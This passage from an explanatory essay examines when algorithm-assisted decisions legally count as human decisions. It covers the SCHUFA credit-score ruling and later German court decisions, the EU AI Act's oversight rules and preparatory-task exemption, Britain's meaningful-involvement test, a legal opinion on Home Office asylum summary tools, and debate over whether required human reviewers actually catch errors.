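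The objection is also weaker if the quick review involved little scrutiny to begin with. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which anchoring increased when people had less time to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. An agency that can add only one step should therefore ask for a short first judgment in every case, so that agreeing with the algorithm takes as much work as disagreeing.

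Delay can harm people too. An asylum claimant may spend longer in temporary accommodation because caseworkers read every transcript twice, and someone who needs a benefit advance can't wait for a second file. An agency could make urgent payments first and review a sample afterwards. That would work poorly for arrests, because a later review can't give back time spent in jail.

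## What the law counts as a human decision

An agency that uses none of these procedures can still say that a human made the decision. Whether that is legally true depends on which stages count as part of the decision. If only the final approval counts, a person is almost always involved, but if the score or summary behind it also counts, the legal decision may have been made before that person opened the file.

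### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. On a narrow reading, an organisation could avoid these limits by having an employee confirm whatever the software produced.

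The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

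The Court applied the three conditions of Article 22 to the score instead of the loan refusal.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability or economic situation.
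3. It must affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

The Court concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether the lender grants credit. A bank employee's later review of the application doesn't change that, because nobody intervened in the scoring.

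The judges also wanted to close a gap that could leave people without an explanation of their score. If the score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, because it wouldn't have made a decision. The bank would have to explain its own automated decisions, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The Court relied on how often a low score led to a refusal. It did not examine whether bank employees contested the score. Some accounts make the ruling sound more like a finding about careless staff. In *Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection regulator's research lab, Barot (2024) writes that employees never contested the score and that the Court therefore found their intervention meaningless.

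A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores is weaker evidence of the score's influence than it seems. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 such applicants. If it would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and debts, the score changed the outcome in only five cases, but if it would have refused only 20, the score changed the outcome in 75.

### How later rulings apply or limit SCHUFA

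The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Other courts can therefore accept the ruling and still disagree about whether the same company's scores count as decisions. German courts have done so, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

| Court | What it accepted or required as proof | Result |
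|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, 2024 | An abstract risk that the score determines decisions | Banned automated scoring and forwarding of scores |
| Bamberg, 2025 | Commercial use of the score, and letters from banks | Banned purely automated scoring of the claimant; €1,000 |
| Bayreuth, 2025 | A presumption of influence that SCHUFA could rebut | €3,000 for several violations |
| Munich and Nuremberg higher courts, 2025 | Proof that the score determined a particular decision | Claims failed |

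SCHUFA said it would appeal the first three judgments. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) bases the presumption on the fact that lenders pay for the scores. The court reasoned that in highly automated consumer lending, a negative result will nearly always lead to a refusal, though other factors may matter more for large loans.

The higher courts reject any general presumption that a score influenced the lender's decision. In an order of July 2025, OLG München (2025) took the view that Article 22 protects people from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the creation of a score. Claimants must show that a decision in their own case rested at least decisively on the score. The higher courts also point out that German law requires lenders to consider income, assets and other factors. That is a reason not to presume influence in every case,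 but a legal duty to consider income doesn't show how much weight a bank gives it. Applicants rarely know how a bank used their score, so placing the burden of proof on them partly reopens the gap that the Court of Justice wanted to close.

Sometimes the process leaves little doubt that no human made the decision. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an energy supplier that confirmed an Austrian customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process, found that no human had taken part in the rejection, and applied Article 22 to KSV1870, the agency that had supplied the score. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since restated the test, under which profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what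 the third party does.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon narrow the rule there. At a hearing in June 2026, its judges indicated that calculating a score isn't necessarily automated decision-making (Ad Hoc News, 2026). They planned to rule on 21 October.

SCHUFA's reasoning fits scores better than other kinds of preparatory work. A court can compare low scores with refusals, but an asylum summary contains no verdict to compare with the caseworker's. In the missing-fact example, leaving out one fact led a careful reviewer to reject 60% of one group's valid claims. The summaries determined many of those outcomes, but a claimant would struggle to prove this, and a court might not regard a summary as profiling.

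### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of systems, not only individual decisions. It lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, access to public benefits and the examination of asylum claims. Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

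Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name. Developers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. This requirement is modest, since it doesn't oblige anyone to show that overseers catch errors, and general warnings had mixed effects in experiments. The power to reverse an output also does little to help a caseworker who can't tell that a summary omits something.

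A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as face searches. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislation can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. Two examiners may catch more mistakes than one, but a close lookalike can fool both.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, conclude that the Act only partly puts its aims into practice. Their criticisms include how it divides oversight duties between the developer and the organisation using the system, and its lack of rules on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. Duration matters if reviewers become less vigilant over years of use.

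Barot would prefer people to judge a case before they see the system's answer, but Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require this. Barot also considers a front-end algorithm that sends some cases to a person and lets software decide the rest. In Barot's view, such a system would satisfy the GDPR and the AI Act only if people were involved at several levels.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

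Many front-end algorithms may never have to comply with Article 14. Under Article 6(3), a system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The article lists four situations in which this applies, including when the system is intended only to perform a preparatory task for a human assessment. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, give examples such as searching and indexing files, processing text and speech, and translating documents.

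A search can leave a page of a referral unread, and a summary can leave out the fact that a claim depends on. The Act nevertheless treats such tasks as having little effect on the assessment that follows.

The Act doesn't bind the Home Office, but suppose an asylum authority in an EU country bought the same summary tool. The developer could argue that summarising an interview is plainly preparatory, because a person assesses the claim afterwards. The authority's critics could reply that a tool which influences what the caseworker knows can materially influence the outcome. The text can be read either way. The exemption applies where any one of the four situations exists, which suggests that being preparatory is enough. But the Act presents those situations as cases without significant risk, which suggests that a preparatory tool with a large influence shouldn't qualify.

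The developer judges this first. It must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. A developer that has tested only whether the system's summaries are accurate may not know whether they influence decisions.

The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which always counts as high-risk, even if its task is only preparatory. This rule covers credit scores, predictions of reoffending and most models that use personal data to select benefit claimants for checks. The AI Act therefore treats scores much as the SCHUFA judgment did, in which the Court refused to regard a score as a merely preparatory act.

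Whether a summary tool profiles people may depend on its prompt, so a regulator would need to see the prompt. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes evaluating a person's reliability or behaviour. A tool that condenses an interview in the order the claimant told it probably doesn't do this. If the tool is also prompted to identify inconsistencies that bear on the claimant's credibility, the argument that it is profiling the claimant is much stronger.

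The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, with examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, but the Commission missed that deadline. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge may have to decide how much influence a preparatory tool can have, which could take years. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

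### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can define by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

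The British test focuses on the person's part in the decision, while the SCHUFA judgment focuses on the score's influence. Suppose a caseworker approves a software recommendation after one second. She contributes almost nothing, so the decision is probably solely automated. Now suppose another caseworker thinks hard about a claim for 49 minutes, then refuses it because the summary left out the central fact. Her involvement looks meaningful, even though the omission determined the result. British courts can consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

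Failing the test also has milder consequences than before. Organisations can now make most solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity and political opinions. Asylum claims contain a lot of this data, so whether a caseworker was meaningfully involved would still matter a great deal there.

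DWP's model for benefit advances shows that one process can contain several decisions. Caseworkers don't see the model's score, which is good evidence that they decide refusals themselves. But the pause in payment comes before any caseworker looks at the request, and it could be a separate automated decision if the delay, typically one day, is significant enough.

### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

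Barristers advising Open Rights Group on the Home Office's asylum tools concluded that, from what they knew, caseworkers did not appear to be delegating their decisions to software. Their data protection arguments concern the accuracy of personal data and the claimant's rights to an explanation, access and correction, not Article 22.

Much of their case rests instead on public law, the rules on how officials must reach decisions. A caseworker must personally consider all the relevant evidence, even if a tool has already taken it into account. If the caseworker relies on a summary that omits something important and doesn't properly examine the transcript, the refusal may be unlawful even though a human made it. It may also be unlawful if it rests on a significant factual mistake in the summary. Public law suits summaries better than Article 22 does, because the court can ask whether the caseworker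 considered the missing fact without first deciding whether the summary was a "decision".

The barristers also argue that the department must make adequate enquiries into the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions. They rely too on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids returning people to torture or inhuman treatment and therefore requires a rigorous assessment of that risk. In their view, using AI is compatible with this duty if there are proper safeguards and a person really makes the final decision.

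The government says the summary tool is only an aid and that caseworkers can't use it to decide a claim. The barristers accept that the complaint about ignored evidence would no longer apply if caseworkers also read all the evidence, as the Home Office requires. The barristers wrote that they could find no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to consider the source material in full, but they quote an earlier freedom of information reply from the department saying that caseworkers still had to review the whole transcript.

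The barristers doubt that caseworkers can follow this rule and still save much time. The audit trail they recommend could settle the matter, because it would record each step of the decision and help confirm that the caseworker hadn't bypassed the source material. It could show that a caseworker never opened a transcript and so can't have read it, though opening a transcript doesn't prove that someone read it.

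Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the principles of the government's own AI Playbook, and referred to the projects' pilots in its explanation. This could help a court judge whether the department acted reasonably. It doesn't prove illegality, because the barristers thought it unlikely that the Playbook as a whole legally binds the department.

The opinion is an argument commissioned by a campaign group, not a ruling, and a court might reject parts of it. Its most practical demand is that the department tell claimants about the tool and give them the summary. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, Open Rights Group believes the opinion opens the way for claimants to bring legal challenges, but claimants who don't know that a summary exists are unlikely to do so.

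### A California rule on AI-drafted police reports

California's 2025 law on police reports, Senate Bill 524, regulates the preparatory document directly. If an officer uses AI to write any part of an official report, the report must disclose this. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. The police must also keep the first draft and record who used the software and which audio or video recordings it used.

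A signature alone would have the same weakness as any other human approval, but under this law a defence lawyer who obtains the draft and the recording can check what the signature covers. A similar rule for asylum summaries would preserve the summary with the transcript and identify it to the claimant and the tribunal. Nobody would have to decide whether the summary had in effect determined the decision.

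### Whether a required reviewer protects the agency or the person

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can nevertheless make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a biased score by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame instead of the officials who bought the software or the company that sold it.

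Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. He also wants the public and its representatives to be able to examine that justification before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't conclude that software should decide alone. His argument is strongest when an agency has never tested its reviewers, and weaker when they have a record of correcting errors, as hotline staff in Allegheny County did when a fault produced wrong scores.

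Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Corrêa and colleagues argue that since an AI system can't be held legally liable, having a human overseer means that someone can be held responsible. They also value empathy. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that the student is caring for siblings, and can then extend a deadline instead of applying the usual standard. The GDPR reflects part of this idea. Where it allows automated decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, it gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

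This is a good reason to let people challenge a decision before a human reviewer, but a weaker reason to trust the person who first approved it. The Eritrean boy could tell a reviewer that soldiers came to his school, and the reviewer could check the transcript and change the outcome. But this works only if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree, and the boy knows what the summary left out.

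An agency could satisfy both sides by proving in advance that its reviewers catch errors and by giving people a real chance to contest decisions afterwards. Satisfying both is harder when the agency can't prove that its reviewers catch errors. Green would not let it use the algorithm. Allowing the algorithm with only a right of challenge leaves the affected people to find the errors, and those whom a selection algorithm wrongly passes over may have no decision to challenge.
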